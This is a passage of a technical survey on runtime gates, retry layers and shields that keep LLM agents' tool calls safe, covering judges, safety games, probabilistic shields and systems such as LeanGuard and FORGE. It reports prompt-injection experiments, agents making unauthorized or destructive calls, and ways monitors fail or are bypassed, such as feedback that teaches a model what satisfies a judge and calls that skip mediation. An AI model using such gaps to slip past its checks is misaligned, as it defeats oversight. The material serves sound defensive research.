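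These judges saw only the instruction text, not the surrounding conversation, which makes the task unusually hard. Another of Ray's tests used pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction, which came from the user in one case and from an untrusted document in the other. A judge that couldn't see where the instruction came from could only guess. When given that context, a judge built on a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized call the higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs. A judge built on a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest.

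### Blocking changes what the model does next

The certificate and the trade-off curve both treat the proposals as fixed, but in a retry loop, the next proposal depends on whether the layer blocked the last one. Ray uses two hypothetical systems to prove that data collected without a gate may be insufficient in this case. The systems behave identically when nothing blocks them, and their judges have identical error rates. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A developer who only has logs from before the gate was switched on can't tell which system they have.

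Ray also ran a Qwen2.5 7B agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing attacks, without a gate and with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3B gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the 3B gate still cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

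A second run compared the same 389 episodes with and without each gate. With the 3B gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocked calls that changed what the agent did next. Some may be due to chance, because results varied between runs of the same setup. Without any gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of these episodes in the first run and 38 in the second.

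### Choosing checks and budgets

Requirements that must always hold need exact checks, and a judge should decide only what code can't. For the shop, those requirements are the cap, the customer's ownership of the order and the payment method. Ray gives similar advice for spending caps and authentication, and also proves which policies a gate can enforce exactly. That result is relevant to shields too.

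For the judged part, if the shop accepts a 3% chance that a request ends in a bad refund, its budget is the largest number of attempts k for which b(1 − r^k)/(1 − r) is at most 0.03. With the values from the first table, three attempts give 2.8% and four give 3.7%, so the budget is three. The shop should also stop before any attempt whose expected cost from bad refunds exceeds the expected benefit from good ones.

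The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts allowed. On a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that using a model judge to filter a single attempt reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. These results treat a wrong repair as no worse than no repair, so a shop that loses money on every bad refund would want a stricter threshold from the start.

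When asking for a retry, it seems safe to tell the model why an exact check failed, as long as the message reveals no private data and other checks cover the rest of the requirement. But when a judge rejects a refund because the evidence is weak, a detailed explanation may mostly show the model what to write to get the judge's approval. Sending such cases to staff after the first rejection is probably better.

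All of this depends on measured error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's errors from a small set of outputs with known labels, by counting how often the judge's verdict is positive for each label. In a retry loop, the developer should do this separately for each attempt number, with the gate running and the real error messages in place. First attempts usually make up most of the logs, so an overall average can hide a high share of bad outputs among third attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that accuracy with many attempts generally can't be predicted from accuracy with few.

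Small samples are a problem here too. If staff review 300 refunds released on the third attempt and find nothing wrong, about 1% of all such refunds could still be bad.

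## How does a shield work, and how does it differ from a retry layer?

A validator that checks one output at a time can accept an action that leaves the program with no acceptable next action. Retrying doesn't help at that point, because anything the model proposes will break a rule. A shield prevents this by forbidding the earlier action. Shields grew out of research on security monitors, which check a program's actions as it runs.

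### From security monitors to shields

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies such a monitor can enforce. Schneider's monitor is an automaton that reads a program's actions one at a time and halts the program if the next action would violate the policy. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as showing that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor bases its decisions only on the actions so far, so it can't act on a violation that no finite history shows.

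In *Edit automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the monitor more options. An edit automaton can halt the program, suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. It can therefore enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) generated the monitor automatically from a list of properties for reactive systems, such as hardware controllers, which respond continually to their inputs. Their shield corrects the system's output when it would break a property, and may then keep deviating from the system's output for at most k steps. They tested it on two hardware designs and a set of common specification patterns. They argue that computing a shield remains practical because even a complex system usually has only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to write down.

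### How to compute a shield

Reinforcement learning agents try actions to learn which ones earn rewards, and some of these actions may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield to this setting. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Each second, 1 to 2 liters flow in if the inflow valve is open, and 0 to 1 liter flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to save energy, but the shield needs no information about energy.

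The construction works like this:

1. The developer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". A program translates them into a *specification automaton*, whose state records as much of the history as the rules require. For the tank, this includes how long ago the valve last switched.
2. The developer describes which observations can follow each action, here how far the water level can move in a second. This is the *environment abstraction*. It must include everything the real tank can do, and it may include more. It contains no probabilities.
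3. A program combines the two automata into a *safety game* between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other. The tank's game has 602 states. The agent wins if it never breaks a rule, however long the game lasts.
4. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can always win.
5. In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

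Step 4 starts with W₀, the set of all states in which no rule has been broken. Each round then keeps only some of them:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where some action keeps every possible successor in Wᵢ.

In other words, each round deletes the states in which every action could lead out of the set. A deletion can leave other states without a good action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The result is the *greatest fixed point*, the largest set that survives another round intact. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. "Every possible successor" is the demonic reading from the first section, applied to the environment. (In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the agent receives the latest observation before it acts, which changes the order of the choices but not the method.)

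The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 liters if nothing flows out. From 93 liters the level reaches at most 99. Opening the valve at 94 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but the level could then reach 100, which the rules count as an overflow. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve may open again.

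Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the agent never breaks a rule and always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would create some chance of a violation whatever the agent did next.

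A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, much as a mask limits the next token in constrained decoding. A *post-posed* shield checks the action after the agent chooses it, passing it on if it is permitted and replacing it with a permitted one if not. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first permitted action. Post-posed shields work with any agent, while preemptive ones need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions.

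When the shield replaces an action during training, the developer can penalize the agent for the rejected action or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

#### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of simulated task. The shields whose computing times they report took two seconds or less.

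In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit colored regions without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shielded robot reached the maximum reward, but a robot trained with large penalties instead of a shield didn't. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and wasn't penalized for rejected ones found the best path.

A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. Agents controlling the water tank found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

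The proof guarantees that there are no violations if the abstractions were right, so the real finding is that the agents learned faster, though the tasks were small. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

### The lock example

The refund assistant needs a shield's lookahead if its rules can trap it. Suppose the assistant can lock an order's record so that no other payment changes it, and that the lock has three rules:

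- The assistant may hold the lock for one step only.
- It may release the lock only if it has completed an identity check.
- The check can't run while the assistant holds the lock, because the check needs the record.

At each step the assistant can wait, run the check, take the lock or release it. Releasing the lock also clears the result of the check, so the assistant must run the check again before the next refund. The table shows the state each action leads to.

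| State | Wait | Check | Take | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, unchecked | Free, unchecked | Free, checked | Held, unchecked | Not available |
| Free, checked | Free, checked | Free, checked | Held, checked | Not available |
| Held, unchecked | **Violation** | **Violation** | Not available | **Violation** |
| Held, checked | **Violation** | **Violation** | Not available | Free, unchecked |

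Suppose the model proposes to take the lock before running the check. A validator that compares this step with the three rules accepts it, because no rule mentions taking the lock. On the next step, the validator has to reject both a release, because there has been no check, and a check, because the lock is held. When the retry budget runs out, the layer does nothing, so the assistant holds the lock for a second step, which also breaks a rule. No error message or larger retry budget could have prevented this violation.

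The fixed-point computation starts with all four states. The first round deletes "held, unchecked", because every action there leads to a violation. The second round deletes nothing, because each of the three remaining states has an action that leads to one of them. The shield therefore forbids taking the lock in "free, unchecked" and permits it in "free, checked". In "held, checked", it permits only releasing the lock.

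The validator would have worked if a developer had written the rule "run the check before taking the lock" by hand. The computation derives this rule from the others, which is more useful when there are dozens of rules and nobody can foresee how they all interact.

#### If a release can fail

Now suppose the server sometimes fails to carry out a release. A release from "held, checked" could then leave the lock in place for a second step. The first round deletes both held states, so the shield never lets the assistant take the lock. The system is safe, but it can't issue a refund that needs the lock.

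A shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Some of the methods in earlier sections also look ahead, but they require only that a good outcome be possible. A token mask keeps a token if some valid ending exists, and Agent-C permits a call if some continuation could still satisfy the rules. Such a check would also forbid taking the lock too early, but it would permit taking the lock after the identity check even if a release could fail, because the release might succeed.

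### When some risk is acceptable

If the server fails to release the lock one time in a million, a shop would probably rather accept the risk than stop issuing refunds. A *probabilistic shield* lets the shop do this. Its model of the environment is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

In the version that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, the developer chooses a number of steps h and a risk limit ε. Let V(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise

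V(s, h) = the minimum over actions of the average of V(s′, h − 1),

where s′ is the next state and the average uses the probabilities for that action. The shield permits an action if this average is at most ε. The number of steps has to be finite because even a tiny risk, repeated forever, eventually leads to an accident.

The article tests this on a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings. In each cell, wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a limit of zero, which made it fly all the way around a building.

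#### A limit on each action doesn't limit the total

These shields apply the limit separately to each decision, so the total risk can exceed it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example, which we retell here as a drone flight in three legs. The last leg always has a 10% risk of a crash. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% risk or a detour with none. The limit for the whole flight is 20%.

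Before the first leg, the shield calculates the risk of taking the shortcut, then a detour, then the last leg. The risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so the shield permits the shortcut. If the drone gets through, taking the shortcut on the second leg and then flying the last leg also carries a 19% risk, so the shield permits the second shortcut too. An agent that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

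*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this drawback. It says that the alternative, restricting the agent because of earlier risks even if they led to no harm, tends to be overcautious and hard to compute.

#### Why no shield can be perfect here

More generally, Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with at least one safe agent.

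For a limit of 50%, the proof uses an agent that a coin toss sends to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a harmless button and one that always causes an accident. An agent that would press the dangerous button only in room 1 has a 50% risk of an accident, which is acceptable, and so does an agent that would press it only in room 2. But an agent that would press it in both rooms always has an accident.

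When an agent in room 1 tries to press the dangerous button, the shield has no information about what the same agent would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the button, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If it permits the dangerous button in both rooms, the third agent has an accident every time. With a limit of zero, the problem disappears because pressing either dangerous button is unacceptable.

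A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it permits both dangerous buttons. Their *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about those paths and blocks both buttons. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

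A shield can also permit the dangerous button in one room and block it in the other. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, because it can't permit any more agents without exceeding the limit. They prove that every environment has at least one saturated shield but give no general method for computing one. Instead, their program approaches one gradually, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and going through a log of choices the agent wanted to make. It permits each choice if even the riskiest agent that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because permitting the button in room 1 rules out permitting the one in room 2.

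The program can also do this while the agent is running, but it has to wait until the end of each episode to use the new shield. If it updated the shield mid-episode, a run that reached room 1 or room 2 would unlock the dangerous button in that room, so every run could end in an accident.

The table shows results for agents that pursue rewards without regard to safety, with a risk limit of 20%. Each cell gives the accident risk, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted. The "per-action limit" is a common type of shield that caps the risk each action may add.

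| Task (risk without a shield) | No avoidable risk | Per-action limit | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor (12.5%) | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Power management (47.9%) | 0%; 77.1% | **47.9%**; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Drone (24.0%) | 0%; 20.7% | **24.0%**; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Larger drone task (91.2%) | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

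In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without any shield, yet the strictest shield blocked 98% of its actions. In the power and drone tasks, the per-action shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task, a per-action shield did better than the guaranteed ones because it allowed more actions and still kept the risk below 20%. But a developer would have to measure the risk for that particular agent to know this.

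### What if the environment model is wrong?

All of these guarantees assume that the model of the environment is right. Developers often have to estimate its probabilities from data, and a rare failure may not appear in the data. If a release succeeded in all 100 trials, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 3.6%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes the shield from such intervals. It treats the environment as an adversary that may choose any probabilities within them. The method sets the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true values. If they do, the risk limit holds.

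The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that used simple estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level except in one version of Pacman, where the smallest samples gave intervals too wide for any robust shield to meet it. Agents with robust shields also earned less reward until more data was available. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so the experiments could miss risks slightly above the allowed level.

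Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield permits every safe agent and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the result about the two rooms because their agents provide more information than just their next action. Before each step, the agent must also divide its remaining risk budget among the possible outcomes. Before the coin toss, for example, it could assign a risk of 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, which averages 50%. The shield can then apply the assigned limit in whichever room the agent enters.

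Better estimates don't fix a model that leaves out a possible outcome. No number of samples can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have to assume either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops restricting the agent once the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. The agent then wins the safety game automatically, so the shield permits every action from then on. This is reasonable for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the abstraction, but it can be dangerous in practice. Suppose the water tank's inflow can reach 3 liters per second instead of 2. Opening the valve at 93 liters could then bring the level to 102 within three seconds. The first jump of 3 liters contradicts the abstraction, so the shield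 would stop restricting the agent just as the tank was about to overflow. The program should at least raise an alarm when this happens.

The shield also needs the correct current state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software in which the developer writes a function that converts the agent's observations into a state of the model. If this function indicates that the lock is free when it isn't, the shield uses the wrong row of the table. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a vehicle out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the vehicle's vision system classifies objects correctly.

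If the system ends up outside the winning region, there may be no permitted action left. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits the actions with the lowest risk. The overview article also suggests a preset action, such as braking or landing, which is a simple form of backup controller.

Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shields, partly because building the model takes expertise and effort. Their software generates models for a family of grid worlds, but developers still have to write their own for other environments.

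### What can a gate enforce?

Ray proves exactly which policies a runtime gate can enforce. Ray's gate receives the history of actions that have taken effect and the next proposal. It decides whether to allow, block or replace the proposal before an irreversible action happens. The theorem assumes that any yes-or-no facts the gate looks up are correct, and it asks for two things:

- **Soundness:** whatever the model proposes, the actions that take effect never break the policy.
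- **Transparency:** if the model's proposals comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them.

A gate can achieve both if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize which histories are permitted, meaning that they could still continue without a violation.

For one half of the proof, a gate that can recognize permitted histories enforces the policy by blocking any action that would make the history impermissible. For the other half, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then some infinite run breaks the policy even though every finite prefix of it could have continued acceptably. At each step of this run, the history including the next action is also the start of a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow that action. The gate therefore allows the entire run, which breaks the policy.

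Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the model proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, because the confirmation may still come. If it never comes, the gate can't take the payment back. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by buffering the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. It can enforce more than Ray's gate because delaying an action doesn't count as interference for an edit automaton. A shop could do the same by keeping payments pending, as long as nothing requires the money to move before the confirmation.

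A gate needs enough memory to recognize the permitted histories. For the cap of 100 per order, it needs a running total for each order. Ray shows that for rules like this, where totals only increase and the gate compares them with fixed limits, a program can determine in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test them for zero, no program can determine this in every case.

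#### When blocking is itself a violation

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect outside the program, but this isn't true of the lock. In the state "held, checked", the assistant has to release the lock on the next step. If the model proposes something else, the gate can block it, but then the assistant holds the lock for too long. Even a gate that recognizes every permitted history fails here, because the violation comes from doing nothing. Basin separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and no monitor can stop time from passing.

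A post-posed shield handles this case by replacing the model's action with the lock's release. A retry loop may not have time to ask the model again. If each call takes one step, the lock's deadline passes before the second reply arrives.

### Shields and retry layers compared

The two designs also suit different kinds of output. The shields described so far choose from a finite list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended shields to rules about richer data than true-or-false facts. Such data could include amounts of money, but free text is still much harder to describe in a formal rule.

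| | Retry layer | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Usually checks only whether this output breaks a rule | Checks whether the agent can stay safe afterward |
| Environment model | Not needed, though the validator may look up current facts | Required, and the guarantee depends on it |
| Type of output | Free text or structured data | Usually one of a finite set of actions |
| After a rejection | Asks the model again, then uses the fallback | Substitutes a permitted action, or offers only permitted ones from the start |
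| Is there always a permitted action? | Not guaranteed | Yes, for an absolute shield, if the agent starts in the winning region and the model is right |
| Interference with acceptable behavior | Depends on the validator's false rejects | As little as possible for an absolute shield, given the model, but a cautious model can forbid a lot |

Substitution works well for a valve because the shield can easily produce either setting and check which one is safe. It works less well for the refund assistant because a substituted refund may be the wrong amount, as can happen with the `fix` action in Guardrails AI. Asking the model again at least produces a new proposal based on the conversation.

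A developer can combine the two designs by putting the shield's list of permitted actions in the retry message. In Ray and Goyal's text-adventure games, a list of legal commands accounted for most of the benefit of feedback. A shield's list would also leave out commands that are legal now but lead to a trap.

Many rules don't need a shield. For the cap of 100, the fixed-point computation starts with every state in which no order has exceeded the cap, and it deletes none of them because the shop can always decline to pay. A validator that compares each refund with the ledger therefore permits the same refunds as a shield would. The same is true of any rule that always stays satisfied while the program does nothing. Before building a model of the environment, a developer can look for the rules that waiting would break, such as the lock's time limit.

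## What happened when shields were placed around language-model agents?

The shield on a water tank only has to track the water level and the time since the valve last switched. A language-model agent's state, however, is a transcript of prompts, calls and replies that grows with every step, so a developer first has to decide which facts the shield will track.

### Turning a transcript into facts

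The simplest shields track a handful of yes-or-no facts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses four for an agent that has to make an authorized change to production files: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Four facts have at most 16 combinations, or states, and the shield lists the permitted tools for each. The list always includes HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the episode.

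*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a longer memory, whose policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the trusted records and checks a journal of earlier events. A rule can require that a condition was true at the previous relevant event, was true at least once before, or has stayed true since some other event. It can also count only events about the same order, so that looking up order A17 doesn't count as looking up order A18.

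FORGE, the Datalog system by Palumbo and colleagues from the first section, builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge from each event to the later events that may depend on it. A model's reply depends on every message in its prompt. Rules can follow these edges backward. One rule marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a similar rule tracks secrets. A third rule blocks an email to an outside recipient if the email depends on both untrusted input and secrets.

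For these rules, an unnecessary edge only causes extra blocking. But if a rule permits an action because it depends on an approval, an unnecessary edge could connect the action to an approval meant for something else and wrongly allow it.

LeanGuard and FORGE are validators that check a proposed call against the rules and what has happened so far. Unlike Baheri and Wei's shield, they don't compute whether the call could lead to a dead end, so with only the three rules from the lock example, both would let the agent take the lock before the identity check.

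### A risk bound that holds for every model

Baheri and Wei use ordinary logs of earlier runs to bound the chance that an agent causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. The method works like this:

1. For each state and action, the developer lists the states that could come next. The list needs no probabilities. It may include too much but must not leave anything out.
2. Before opening the logs, the developer fixes the number of observations, n, to use for each pair of state and action. The program estimates probabilities from exactly the first n and ignores the rest. This matters because an agent's earlier results affect how often it returns to a situation, so the total number of observations isn't independent of what they show.
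3. The program allows for all probabilities within a distance β of the estimate. If a pair has fewer than n observations, the program allows for any probabilities over the listed outcomes.
4. It calculates the highest risk that any agent could create with permitted actions, under the worst probabilities from step 3.
5. If this risk exceeds the limit, the program forbids one action in one state and calculates again. It prefers to forbid actions that add a lot of risk and that the task rarely needs.

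The distance is

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs mislead. β adds up the differences over all outcomes, so at most β/2 of the probability can move from good outcomes to bad ones.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs with two outcomes each, and δ is 5%. If all of the first 4,000 logged attempts to release a lock succeeded, β is 0.064, so the program allows for a failure rate of up to 3.2%. With only 100 attempts, all successful, it allows for up to about 20%. The standard interval in the last section ended at 3.6% for 100 successful attempts. The 20% figure is higher partly because the bound has to hold for all 100 pairs at once.

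The program treats any action missing from the logs as certain to have the worst outcome on its list, so the developer needs enough logs of normal work but doesn't need any of accidents.

For a state s with h steps left, step 4 computes

V(s, h) = the maximum over permitted actions of the highest average of V(s′, h − 1) that step 3 allows.

The probabilistic shields in the last section used the minimum risk over actions, which assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Baheri and Wei use the maximum, which allows for a model that always chooses the most dangerous permitted action. This again treats the model's choices as demonic nondeterminism, now combined with probabilities for the environment. The limit also applies to the whole task, so many small permitted risks can't add up to exceed it.

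By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent behind the shield has a risk above the computed bound. A shop could therefore switch to a new model without recomputing the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and environment stay the same. The number of retries doesn't affect the bound either, because a blocked proposal changes nothing outside the program and doesn't count as a step.

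The bound can be much higher than the real risk. In a 7×7 grid where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk, one shield had a bound of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. It forbade about half of all state-action pairs, in large part because step 2 ignores surplus observations. A shield that used all of them would have forbidden about a quarter.

#### If the facts leave something out

The guarantee assumes that stopping is always possible and safe, that the tools respond the same way to every model, and that the lists in step 1 are complete. Above all, it assumes that the probabilities of what happens afterwards depend only on the current facts and the next action, not on the rest of the transcript.

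This last assumption is easy to break. Suppose the shop's facts include "the assistant has looked up the order" but not which order. After the assistant looks up A17, the shield has to treat a refund on A18 the same as a refund on A17, because both are in the same state. Refunds in this state might almost always go well in the logs, because past assistants refunded the order they had looked up. A new model that refunds a different order could have a much higher risk than the bound.

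Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state and action are the same. With all four facts, the previous state didn't help in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, it helped in 4 of 7. The test covers only situations in the logs and can miss other kinds of dependence, so it can show that a list of facts is inadequate but not that it is adequate.

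A developer can also add a safety margin. If the rest of the transcript can change the outcome probabilities by a total of at most η at each step, the bound over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. For 10 steps and η = 0.02, this adds 10 percentage points, so the margin is practical only when the facts are nearly complete.

### Seven agents behind one shield

For the file-system test, Baheri and Wei collected 4,000 simulated runs by a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact blocked nothing and reported no risk, yet a hostile agent running under it caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's own shield blocked about 4% of the 96 state-action pairs and prevented the same agent from causing any harm.

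They then placed seven agents behind the same shield: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models, each model run at temperatures 0 and 1. Each agent ran 150 episodes, 39 of them with an attack. When an agent proposed a forbidden call, the program blocked it and asked again. After blocking four calls in a row, the program used HALT. The table shows the five agents for which the paper gives full results.

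| Agent | Unsafe episodes: alone → with shield | Completed tasks: alone → with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% → 0% | 59.3% → 59.3% | 6.1 |

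None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended unsafely. That count alone shows only, with 95% confidence, that each agent's rate of unsafe episodes was below 2%. The theorem gives a stronger result, but its assumptions are easier to satisfy in a small simulator than in a real company's file system.

Retries raised the 3B model's completion rate. This model tended to change the file permissions before it had confirmation. When the program blocked the call and asked again, the model often got the confirmation and then finished the task. If the program had used HALT at the first refusal, all of these episodes would have ended there. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 always started with the same forbidden call, never completed a task, and always ended with HALT. The 7B model was unsafe only in episodes with an attack, and the shield blocked only the 39 calls that the attacks caused.

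### Rule checkers and what their guarantees cover

LeanGuard's policies contain three kinds of rules. A *permit* puts a call in an authorized class, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* rules a call out. LeanGuard lets a call through if and only if

at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check causes an error.

The last condition prevents the problem described in the first section, where Datalog treated a missing ledger entry as "not yet refunded". LeanGuard treats missing data as an error, so the call doesn't go ahead.

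Sankar and colleagues also defined what the rules mean in temporal logic, separately from the program that evaluates them. They proved in Lean that the program allows a call exactly when the call and its history satisfy that definition. Lean checks this proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so individual calls don't need proofs.

LeanGuard also handles the shop's two simultaneous refunds of 60. It records each admitted call in the journal before the tool runs, and the record counts against any quota even while the result is unknown. If LeanGuard checks the two refunds one after the other, the second check includes the first refund and fails.

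LeanGuard accepts a customer's approval only once, and only for the exact call with the details the customer saw. However, the proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes a recorded approval. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

FORGE's guarantee depends on the two conditions from the first section, complete mediation and accurate facts. To achieve complete mediation, Palumbo and colleagues wrap the functions that several agent frameworks use to call tools and the functions that two common Python libraries use to send web requests. A program that opens a network connection in some other way bypasses FORGE.

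*Faithful observation* is the requirement for accurate facts. FORGE helps by delaying each decision until the graph includes everything the proposed action is known to depend on. But if one wrapped function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may decide before it has recorded all of their messages. If both conditions hold, a call that the policy denies never runs.

LeanGuard's guarantee holds only under the same two conditions. Sankar and colleagues tested it on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy took effect, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With it, no such calls took effect, as the proof implies.

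The rules written in Lean may still leave out part of what the company wants. Sankar and colleagues had a model judge check episodes against the benchmark's original plain-English policy. It flagged violations in 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and feedback. Some of the remaining flags were mistakes. For example, the judge flagged 18 roaming activations because it didn't have the record showing that the customer's phone was abroad. Others concerned rules missing from the Lean policy, such as not transferring customers to staff too early.

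### What agents did after a blocked call

An agent that receives a refusal can correct the call, try something else or repeat the same call. Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal message. A *bare denial* states only that the call did not run, while *feedback* also names the broken rule and gives a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". A blocked action counts as recovered if the agent later meets the missing requirement and LeanGuard allows the action.

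| | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed (72.7% without LeanGuard) | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in the recovery rate was statistically significant, but the difference in completed tasks between the two messages wasn't. Feedback also reduced how often agents immediately repeated a denied call, from 30% of denials to 22%. Most recoveries with either message ended in a completed task, so feedback helped by producing more recoveries.

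This comes closer to a direct test of error messages than the studies in the section on retries, but it doesn't compare the versions on the same rejected calls, because each version started every conversation from the beginning. The 27B model's results show how much chance can matter. It completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%), but in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, the version with feedback never had a call denied.

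Many denied actions should not be recovered, so recovery rates below 10% are not necessarily poor. Of the 1,613 policy denials, 153 were for actions that were never allowed and 191 were for actions the agent had already completed. Another 534 were for calls to tools that belonged to the customer or weren't in the agent's interface.

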